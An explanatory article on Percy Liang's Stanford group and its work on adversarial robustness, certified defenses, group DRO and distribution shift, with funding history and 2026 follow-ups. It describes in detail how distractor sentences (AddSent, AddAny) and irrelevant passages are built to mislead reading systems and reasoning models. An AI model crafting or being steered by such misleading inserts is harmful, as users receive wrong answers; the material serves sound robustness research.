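# Percy Liang's group at Stanford on adversarial robustness and distribution shift

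## The research group and the failures that average accuracy hides

Between 2017 and 2021, Percy Liang's research group at Stanford University produced four pieces of work on how machine learning models can score well on average and still fail badly on some kinds of input. The group built a test that misleads reading systems with a distracting sentence, and a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot push a classifier's error above a computed limit. It later developed group DRO, a training method that focuses on whichever part of the data the model handles worst, and WILDS, a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice, such as coming from different hospitals.

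Liang's group is one of many in the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL). Liang's homepage, *Percy Liang*, also lists the university's natural language processing and machine learning groups, and the four projects draw on both fields. Students led much of the work. Robin Jia, who built the reading test, is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California and still studies how to make language systems reliable, according to Jia's homepage, *Robin Jia*. Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt developed the image proofs. Raghunathan finished a doctorate under Liang in 2021 and teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, according to ICLR's conference biography, *Aditi Raghunathan*. Steinhardt is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and runs Transluce, a nonprofit lab launched in October 2024 that builds tools for analyzing AI systems, according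 to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*.

Shiori Sagawa led group DRO, with Pang Wei Koh and Tatsunori Hashimoto as co-authors, and led WILDS with Koh. Sagawa's page, *Shiori Sagawa*, lists OpenAI as the current employer. Profiles from the research funder Schmidt Sciences, *Pang Wei Koh* and *Tatsu Hashimoto*, list Koh as an assistant professor at the University of Washington and Hashimoto as one at Stanford.

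### What an average leaves out

A developer usually splits a dataset at random, trains a model on the larger part and tests it on the rest. The test data are then in-distribution (ID), meaning they come from the same source as the training data. The main score is average accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. Standard training, technically called empirical risk minimization (ERM), also optimizes an average, the model's average loss over the training examples. The loss function measures how wrong each answer is.

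Suppose a hospital wants a model to spot pneumonia in chest scans. Staff use a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to move, and it leaves a mark in the corner of the image. Most patients whose scans carry the mark have pneumonia and most of the others do not, so a model can do well by looking for the mark. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in most of the training data but has no reliable link to it. If the pattern holds for 95% of patients, and the model is right about 99% of them but only 60% of the rest, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%.

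Someone who saw only the 97% average would not suspect that the model is right for just 60% of patients who do not fit the pattern. In 10,000 scans, it makes 95 mistakes on the 9,500 patients who fit the pattern and 200 on the 500 who do not, so about two-thirds of the errors fall on 5% of the patients. The average also depends on the mix of patients. A field hospital that has only portable scanners will have the mark on every image. If half its patients are healthy, half will not fit the pattern, and a model with the same accuracy on each kind of patient would be right just under 80% of the time.

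ERM gives no reason to fix this. Suppose another model ignores the mark and is 96% accurate on both kinds of patient. In 10,000 scans at the original hospital, it makes 400 mistakes and the mark-reading model makes 295, so ERM would select the mark-reader (as long as lower loss goes with fewer errors). The other model makes fewer mistakes once the exceptions exceed about 8% of patients, and at the field hospital it would make 400 to the mark-reader's 2,050. Whether to give up a point of average accuracy for it depends on how much one expects the mix of patients to change, and a test set from the original hospital contains no information about that.

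The move to the field hospital is a distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. Test data from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The causes of a shift can be ordinary. In a grant proposal reproduced in *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016), Liang pointed to changes in users' preferences and to sensors that black out. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) observed in *WILDS* that such shifts are everywhere in deployed systems but rare in the datasets commonly used in machine-learning research. Researchers who test mostly on in-distribution (ID) data will therefore not see the problem in their scores.

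An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, without changing the right answer. A random sample of ordinary inputs will hardly ever contain one, so a model can have near-perfect average accuracy and still be easy to fool.

### Judging a model by its worst case

The four projects share a form. Choose a set of inputs, or of distributions, that the model ought to handle. Then judge the model by the worst member of that set, or train it so that the worst member comes out as well as possible. Write L(θ, Q) for the average loss of a model with parameters θ on data from a distribution Q. ERM picks θ to make L(θ, P) small, where P stands for the training data. The worst-case version replaces P with a whole set U of distributions:

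minimize over θ: the maximum, over all Q in U, of L(θ, Q)

The name for this is minimax optimization, since it minimizes a maximum. With θ fixed, the inner maximum alone serves as a test.

For small perturbations, U contains every version of the data that an adversary can produce within a perturbation set, meaning the permitted alterations, such as changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε. For groups, U contains one distribution for each predefined subset of the data, such as patients with pneumonia and no mark. For unseen domains, U contains data sources absent from training, such as new hospitals or wildlife cameras.

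Finding the maximum is much harder in some of these cases than in others. With four groups, one computes the average loss for each and takes the largest. An image can be altered in too many ways to test them all, and a search that finds no damaging alteration proves little, so the image project sought a certificate, which is a computed upper bound on error that holds for every attack in the perturbation set. Unseen hospitals are harder still, because nobody can test a model on data that hasn't been collected. WILDS holds out data from some real sources to stand in for the unseen ones.

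Accuracy on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the accuracies on each group, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. The model that is right about 96% of both kinds of patient therefore stays at 96% however the proportions change. This guarantee covers a subpopulation shift, which is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training, but not a new brand of scanner, which changes what the images within each group look like.

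The minimax formula takes U as given, so someone who knows the application has to choose it, and can choose badly. If U is too small, the model is protected only against the shifts its designers thought of. If it is too large, the worst distribution in it is useless as a guide. For example, when U contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its weight on the single hardest example, which may be a blurred scan or a labeling error.

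### Why funders counted this as AI safety research

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so it is a poor measure when a few mistakes can do most of the harm. In an interview accompanying the grant proposal, Kumar quotes Liang as calling average accuracy "not a good interface for AI safety" and asking what anyone is supposed to do with a system that is 80 percent reliable. Liang wanted systems that can reply that they don't know. A refusal is better than a wrong number when a user asks how many painkillers to take.

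The proposal, titled "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness", had gone to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute recommended $255,160 for it. Liang proposed to use minimax optimization to learn models that suit any target distribution within a "safe" family, whereas existing methods aimed at a single target. He also wanted algorithms that recover the underlying reason for a prediction, since a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reason, as the pneumonia model does. The assumptions behind either method might fail in use, so the system would test for this during operation and switch to a fallback when it happened, which looks like a sensible precaution against a badly chosen U.

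One early product of the grant was a 2016 paper by Khani and colleagues on turning questions into formal queries. Their system detects possible failures by checking whether every mapping consistent with the training data gives the same result, and it abstains when they differ. Kumar reports that this guarantees 100% precision under the paper's modeling assumptions, and that it worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. The guarantee covers only the questions the system answers, so its usefulness depends on how often the system abstains.

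A larger sum came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts advanced AI among possible causes of global catastrophe. According to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, Open Philanthropy gave Liang a $25,000 planning grant in March 2017, then recommended $1,337,600 to support him and about three graduate students from July 2017 to July 2021. Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda. His likely topics included making models robust to adversarial attacks, verifying the implementation of machine-learning systems, building models that indicate when they are uncertain, and specifying goals in natural language. The list did not include distribution shift, which had been central to the earlier proposal.

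According to Open Philanthropy, Liang thought researchers could make experimentally verifiable progress on these problems. He also thought the general principles were "reasonably likely to be relevant" to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, although this would be much harder to evaluate. He expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to the risks of advanced AI, which might draw more and better researchers to work on them.

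Experiments can check the progress, but the argument depends mostly on the claim about catastrophic risk, which is open to doubt. A classifier that misreads an image because of altered pixels and an advanced system that pursues the wrong goal may fail for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Still, both could pass a test that covers only familiar conditions. An evaluator of either system needs some way to reason about the cases the test left out, such as considering the worst case over an explicit set. This makes the connection plausible, but it falls well short of showing that a method for images or patient groups will transfer to advanced systems.

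Open Philanthropy, the funder, said it disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most important and promising. It attributed this largely to differing intuitions and did not name the directions in dispute, but said it could easily imagine coming to agree with him. Its program officer, Daniel Dewey, had already come around to Liang's view on one line of research after initial skepticism. Two technical advisers reviewed the proposal and disagreed with Liang and with each other about parts of it, but still recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy chose to leave the agenda open and check in about every six months.

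Open Philanthropy had also said from the start that it wanted to build a pipeline of younger researchers, as well as make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. It later recommended a further $1,500,000 over three years for research under Liang, again citing the pipeline. The pipeline's record is good, since five of the six researchers named above now hold faculty posts. Raghunathan also held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. It is unknown how many of the five would have become faculty without the money.

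### Liang's later work

Liang has since turned to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *Percy Liang*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists robustness among his past topics and describes his current focus as making foundation models more accessible through open source and easier to understand through rigorous benchmarking. The two interests overlapped in 2021, when WILDS appeared at a major conference and Liang and Sagawa co-wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* with 114 others.

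Liang still studies how to trace a model's predictions back to its training data, which his team was already doing at the time of the Future of Life grant. He also works on newer questions, such as how to weight multiple datasets and whether foundation models can simulate societies. His main project in 2026 is Marin, a platform for developing foundation models in public, with open code, data recipes and training logs. He gave an invited talk on it at the ICLR conference in April. The biography for that talk, *Marin* (2026), lists him as a co-founder of Together AI and Simile AI.

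Liang started Marin in 2024 with David Hall. They originally aimed to build a fully open model that matched Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 8B, as Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, and Marin's version equaled or beat it on 16 of 19 evaluations. The latest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and it finished its initial training on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*. The team had published a forecast of its performance beforehand, based on training runs 300 times smaller. The people who build Marin full-time no longer work for Stanford but for Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to bring frontier AI to academia, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains. Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang's foundation provided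 the computing power for the run.

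## Adversarial inputs: a test for reading systems and a proof for image classifiers

An adversarial example must leave the right answer unchanged, which is easier with images than with text. A photo of a cat still shows a cat if every pixel is slightly brighter, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by keeping the original paragraph intact and adding a sentence to the end.

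### Distracting a reading system

Jia and Liang tested systems on SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. The F1 score measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the words a system picks overlap with the true answer. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and humans scored 91.2, so machines seemed close to reading as well as people. They suspected that the systems were mostly looking for words that resembled the question, which works for most paragraphs.

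Their main procedure, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it goes as follows:

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The new question is about something else, so a statement that answers it should not contradict the true answer. If the program finds nothing to change, it gives up and leaves the paragraph as it was.
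2. **Invent a fake answer.** The program sorts the true answer into one of 26 types, each of which has a fixed fake answer. Here the true answer is a proper noun that the software cannot identify as a person, place or organization, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
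4. **Repair and filter.** Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence independently. Three others then throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

AddSent tries each surviving sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving sentence at random, so it needs no access to the system. AddAny produces ungrammatical gibberish. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with whichever other common word or word from the question most reduces the system's expected score. The search can take thousands of queries per question and requires the probability the system assigns to each answer.

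AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang had used only four of these systems to develop the method, so it also worked on systems it had not been tuned to. AddAny lowered the average for those four from 75.7 to 6.7. The gibberish that AddAny found for one system lowered the scores of the others much less, whereas AddSent's sentences transferred well between systems.

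The test would be unfair if the added sentences also misled people, so Jia and Liang gave each question to three crowdworkers and took a majority vote. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates how much the added sentences misled people, because it takes the worst result from up to five versions of the same paragraph, and people sometimes make mistakes on any paragraph. If a group of three errs 3% of the time for reasons unrelated to the added sentence, there is a 14% chance that at least one of five groups will err.

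AddOneSent uses a single version, so it compares people and systems more fairly. People lost 3.4 points under it, and the sixteen systems lost about 29. When AddSent caused a wrong answer, the four main systems took that answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, while people did so 27.3% of the time. Jia and Liang also checked 100 failures of one system by hand and found only one where the added sentence could count as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

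Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability. The reading systems treated "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if they meant the same. An image classifier fooled by invisible noise has the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, since it treats two images that show the same thing as different. The pattern of the reading systems' failures fits overstability. They resisted AddSent more often when the question was short, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the fake sentence to share with it. They also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word.

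Jia and Liang also tried training a system on such sentences. Crowdsourcing repairs for the whole training set would have cost too much, so they ran only the first three steps of AddSent and retrained one system on the original and altered examples. Its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost less than a point on ordinary paragraphs. They then changed the test slightly, using different fake answers and putting the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The retrained system scored 39.2, barely above the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, so its score of 70.4 was weak evidence that it could read.

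### Distractors and reasoning models

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether today's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, recognize and ignore an irrelevant passage. The test used sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each had a second version with an extra passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but played no part in the solution. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, both with and without a request to explain the answer.

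The extra passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 55.1% for the 17 models that reason by default and from 44.3% to 30.4% for the five with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, and the two drops are not statistically distinguishable. But the models that reason by default lost about 17% of their correct answers and those with no reasoning mode about 31%, so the conclusion depends partly on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of correct answers. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss. The wrong answers usually came with a complete, coherent derivation, which makes them hard to spot.

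Meaningless text has a subtler effect. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of questions from four benchmarks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, because gains on some questions largely canceled out losses on others. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points after a correction for chance. Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points on average on a set of hard science questions, but 53 points on the worst-affected tenth. More reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

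### From failed attacks to proofs

A system that withstands AddSent and AddAny might still be misled by a sentence that neither procedure tried. Attacks on image classifiers also give only a lower bound on the worst-case error. If an attack makes a classifier misread 16% of test images, the worst-case error is at least 16%, but another attack might succeed on some of the remaining images.

Researchers kept proposing defenses that withstood every known attack, and others kept breaking them with new attacks. Training against a particular attack can even make matters worse, because a network can lower its training loss by becoming hard for that attack to search, without becoming robust.

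Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, therefore computed an upper bound on how far an attacker can raise the score of a wrong class relative to the right one. Let f(x) be the wrong class's score minus the right class's score for an image x. f(x) is negative when the classifier scores the right class higher, and an attacker tries to make it positive by changing each pixel by at most ε.

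For a linear classifier, the worst case is easy to find. Suppose an image has two pixels, f has weights 2 and −1, and f(x) = −0.5. The best attack raises the first pixel by ε, which adds 2ε to f, and lowers the second by ε, which adds another ε, so the worst possible value of f is −0.5 + 3ε. This is −0.2 at ε = 0.1, so no attack can succeed, but it rises to 0.1 at ε = 0.2, where the attack works. In general, an attacker can add at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

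In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how steeply f rises with each pixel, and it varies from image to image. A simple attack might use only the gradient at x, but f may be much steeper a short distance away. Raghunathan and colleagues used the steepest gradient anywhere in the perturbation set:

f(altered image) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

Here ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The bound holds because the change in f between two images is the sum of the small changes along the straight line between them, and no step can be steeper than the maximum.

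Finding this maximum is itself too hard, so the method loosens the problem until a computer can solve it. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v·σ(Wx), where W and v hold the weights. The function σ acts on each hidden unit separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The slope of σ is always between 0 and 1. Instead of working out which combinations of slopes a real image could produce, the method lets each unit's slope sᵢ take any value in that range. It also introduces a number tⱼ between −1 and 1 for each pixel, since the largest value of t·z over all such t is the sum of the absolute values of z. The maximum gradient is then at most

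max over s and t of tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s

This is a quadratic program, because it multiplies unknowns by each other.

Letting the slopes vary freely can make the bound too loose. Suppose a network has one input and two identical hidden units, with output weights 1 and −1. The units always cancel, so f never changes. But the quadratic program can set one slope to 1 and the other to 0, as if one unit were on and the other off. The maximum gradient is then 1, so the bound allows f to rise by ε when the true change is 0.

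The quadratic program resembles a problem for which no efficient exact method is known, so it needs to be relaxed. Rescaling s to run from −1 to 1 and stacking the number 1, t and s into one vector y turns the objective into ¼⟨M, yyᵀ⟩, where M contains the network's weights and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The matrix yyᵀ contains every product of two unknowns, so the objective is linear in its entries. The problem is still hard because the matrix must come from a single vector y. The semidefinite relaxation drops this requirement and accepts any matrix P that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. Every yyᵀ built from an allowed y meets these conditions, so the new maximum, which standard software can find, is at least as large as the old one and still gives a valid upper bound.

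That software took about ten minutes for each pair of classes, which is far too slow to repeat at every step of training. The solution is to use the dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. For any list of numbers c, one for each of the D entries of y,

max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. To see why, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The first part contributes at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal entries, which cannot exceed D. The second contributes at most the sum of the positive cᵢ.

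The best choice of c makes the two sides equal, but any c gives a valid bound. Training can therefore adjust c and the network's weights together, with the right-hand side as a penalty. This provides a certificate at every step. The main computation is finding the top eigenvector of a matrix.

### Bounds that worked only on their own networks

Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It misread 4.2% of unaltered test images. When each pixel could change by up to ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, a strong attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in whichever direction most increases the loss, raised the error to about 16%. The certificate showed that no attack within this limit could push the error above 35%, so the worst case was between about 16% and 35%. Networks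 trained with simpler penalties on the size of their weights had error rates above 35% against PGD alone.

Kolter and Wong had independently developed a bound based on linear programming. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design and certified that its error could not exceed 26%. This was a better guarantee, although PGD caused a higher error rate on their network (22%). Their method also worked on deeper networks.

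Each method gave a nearly useless bound for the network trained with the other method. The semidefinite bound for Kolter and Wong's network was 93%, and their bound for the semidefinite network was 99%. The guarantees from each network's own method proved that both were much more robust. A high bound could therefore mean that a network was fragile, or only that nobody had trained it using that bound.

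The group's follow-up, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), dealt with this problem for ReLU networks of any depth. It replaces the gradient bound with an exact description of each ReLU, writing z = max(x, 0) as z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0, and then relaxes the products as before. This preserves some of the connections between hidden units, whereas the linear bound treats each unit separately.

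In a small example, two units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −ε and ε. Their sum is at most 2ε. The linear bound allows 3ε because it overestimates each unit without accounting for the other. The new semidefinite bound allows about 2.4ε.

On 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, the follow-up obtained these results (its figures for the older bounds differ slightly from the first paper's):

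| How the network was trained | Error under PGD | First semidefinite bound | Linear bound | New semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the first semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| With Kolter and Wong's linear bound | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| Against the PGD attack, four layers | 9% | does not apply | 100% | 18% |

The last row matters most because that network was trained without any certificate in mind, and the linear bound could not rule out an error on any image. The new bound also beat the older bounds on the networks trained to suit those older bounds. But it took about 25 minutes per example on a four-core computer, or more than two weeks for 1,000 examples. The software of the time could not handle convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Tjeng and Tedrake, who were speeding up exact verification at the same time, reached a certified error of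 7.2% on a convolutional network trained against PGD. On the first network in the table, however, their certified error was 30%, compared with 20% for the new semidefinite bound.

### Certification in 2026

The follow-up's bound is still a benchmark for tightness, and researchers are trying to reduce the computation it requires. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) run quick bounds first and use slower ones only for the wrong classes that the quick bounds cannot rule out. On a small MNIST network, this matched the semidefinite method's certified accuracy and cut the average time by up to 86%.

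According to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the best current methods for training certifiably robust ReLU networks combine the loss under an attack with a very loose upper bound on the loss, computed by tracking only the smallest and largest value each unit could take. Tighter bounds consistently give worse results in training, perhaps because they make the objective harder to optimize. The combined loss is not a valid bound, so a separate verifier has to check the finished network.

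*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the leading methods for larger perturbations of small color photos limit how fast a network's output can change, much as the group's first bound did.

Certified accuracy on color photos remains well below ordinary accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports the best results in its comparisons of smoothing methods, which base predictions on copies of an image with random noise added. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, ordinary accuracy was 85.4% and certified accuracy was 44.3% at a radius of 0.75. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photos, they were 72.3% and 32.7% at a radius of 1.5.

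The radius measures the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. A change as large as these radii allow, spread evenly over a photo, would alter each color value by only about 1.4% of its range on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet at the usual image size.

Even a perfect certificate of this kind would not cover most of the threats a deployed system faces. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, may not care whether anyone sees it. Raghunathan and colleagues conceded in the follow-up paper that many successful attacks are clearly visible, and cited Jia and Liang's sentences as another kind of attack that pixel limits do not cover. They argued that the problem was unsolved even for small pixel changes, and that the mathematics should be useful for harder cases. Their method applies to any attack whose limits can be written as linear or quadratic constraints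 on the input.

This is a good reason to do the research, but it gives limited reassurance to someone deploying a classifier. A sticker in a known position fits the method, since the sticker's pixels can take any value while the rest of the image stays fixed. A misleading sentence or a sign seen from an odd angle is much harder to describe this way.

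## Group DRO: training for the worst-performing group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a list of groups chosen in advance. For example, if a classifier may be relying on the background of a photo, one group could be objects in front of unusual backgrounds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks and found that it often made little difference unless they also stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

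### Groups and the objective

Each group combines a label with a value of the spurious attribute. To control both, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset for training models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify about 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups.

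They also used two existing datasets. In CelebA, which has 162,770 training photos of celebrities, the label is whether the person is blond and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the photos show blond men. In MultiNLI, which has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, the label is whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can do well by treating negation as a sign of contradiction.

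If P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, the objective is

minimize over θ: the maximum, over all groups g, of L(θ, P_g)

This also covers every mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture, like the accuracy, is a weighted average over the groups. If the four losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, an equal mixture of the two hardest groups has a loss of 0.65, and only putting all the weight on the hardest group gives 0.9. The worst mixture is therefore always the hardest group alone, or any mixture of groups that tie for the highest loss.

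### The training algorithm

One could find the group with the highest loss at each step and train only on that. An earlier algorithm worked this way, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each step goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
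2. **Raise the group's weight.** Multiply it by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the model's loss on that example.
3. **Renormalize.** Divide all the weights by their total.
4. **Update the model.** Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose η is 0.5 and there are two groups, one common and one rare, each with a weight of 0.5. The algorithm samples an example from the rare group, and the loss is 1.2. The rare group's weight becomes 0.5 × exp(0.6), or about 0.91. Dividing by the new total of 1.41 gives 0.65 for the rare group and 0.35 for the common one, so the model takes a step 0.65 times the usual size. If the next example comes from the common group and has a loss of 0.2, the weights move back slightly, to about 0.62 and 0.38.

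A group's weight depends on its total loss so far, so a group that stays difficult comes to dominate training. In practice, the algorithm processes examples in small batches and takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex, meaning that a model halfway between two others never has a higher loss than their average loss. After T steps, the expected gap is at most a constant divided by √T. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

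### Networks that fit all their training data

A large network can memorize its training set, including the rare examples, without learning to classify new examples like them. On CelebA, networks trained with ERM and with group DRO both classified nearly every training photo correctly, even in the worst group, but worst-group accuracy on test photos was 41.1% with either method. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high training loss, and once the network has memorized the training set, no group has a high loss.

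The remedy was stronger regularization, which means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. They increased the standard penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 for CelebA and 10,000 for Waterbirds. Separately, they stopped training early, after one pass through the data for the images and three for the sentences. Worst-group test accuracy was as follows:

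| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

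A network under a strong penalty cannot fit every training example, and the training method determines which ones it gets wrong. With ERM, the errors are concentrated in the rare groups, where they barely affect the average. On CelebA, worst-group training accuracy fell to 40.4% with ERM but stayed at 93.4% with group DRO. The penalty also made training accuracy a much better guide to test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new photos. Its average accuracy was about two points lower, at 93.5% compared with 95.8% for ERM.

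This account explains the Waterbirds results less well. Group DRO beat ERM by 17 points there under standard regularization, although both fit the training data perfectly. This may be because group DRO still affects how a network reaches zero loss, and networks that reach it in different ways can classify new images differently.

Even with a strong penalty, the model overfits small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss during training, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps prioritizing the waterbirds after their training loss has fallen below that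 of the landbirds.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points with almost no loss in average accuracy. Setting the adjustment parameter C too high makes the model do better on small groups but worse on large ones.

### Fixed weights

A simpler approach samples every group equally often, which raises the weight of rare groups by a fixed amount. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO after tuning the regularization for each method. Reweighting came close on Waterbirds (88.0% worst-group accuracy against 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ERM. Some groups are harder to fit than others of the same size, and weights based only on size don't account for this.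 On MultiNLI, these weights seem to have made the network concentrate on the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Better fixed weights might exist, but they are not guaranteed to. Suppose there are two groups and three possible models. Model A has losses of 0 and 1 on the two groups, model B has 1 and 0, and model C has 0.6 on both. C is best under group DRO's objective because its worst loss is the lowest. But C never has the lowest weighted loss, whatever the fixed weights are. If the groups have weights w and 1 − w, A's weighted loss is 1 − w and B's is w, so one of them is at most 0.5, while C's is always 0.6.

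This could not happen with a convex loss, because a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each group and would beat C. Sagawa and colleagues proved that in the convex case, the group DRO solution is always a minimizer of the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. But finding those weights requires solving a problem equivalent to group DRO.

### Doing without group labels

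Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to, and labeling thousands of examples by hand is expensive. Someone must also have noticed the spurious correlation. The method tolerates some mistakes in the groups. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender, though, so this is weak evidence about what happens when nobody has identified the spurious correlation.

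Liang's group later developed a method that needs no group labels for the training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model for a limited time, records which training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a new model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. The first model tends to rely on the spurious correlation, so its mistakes include most of the exceptions to it. On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19% of the mistakes, while waterbirds on land were only about 1% of the training images. If the first model trains for too long, it memorizes the exceptions and there are no mistakes left to use.

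Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, averaged over four datasets. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it closed only about half the gap, and the mistakes were much less informative because only 2.2% of them came from the worst group.

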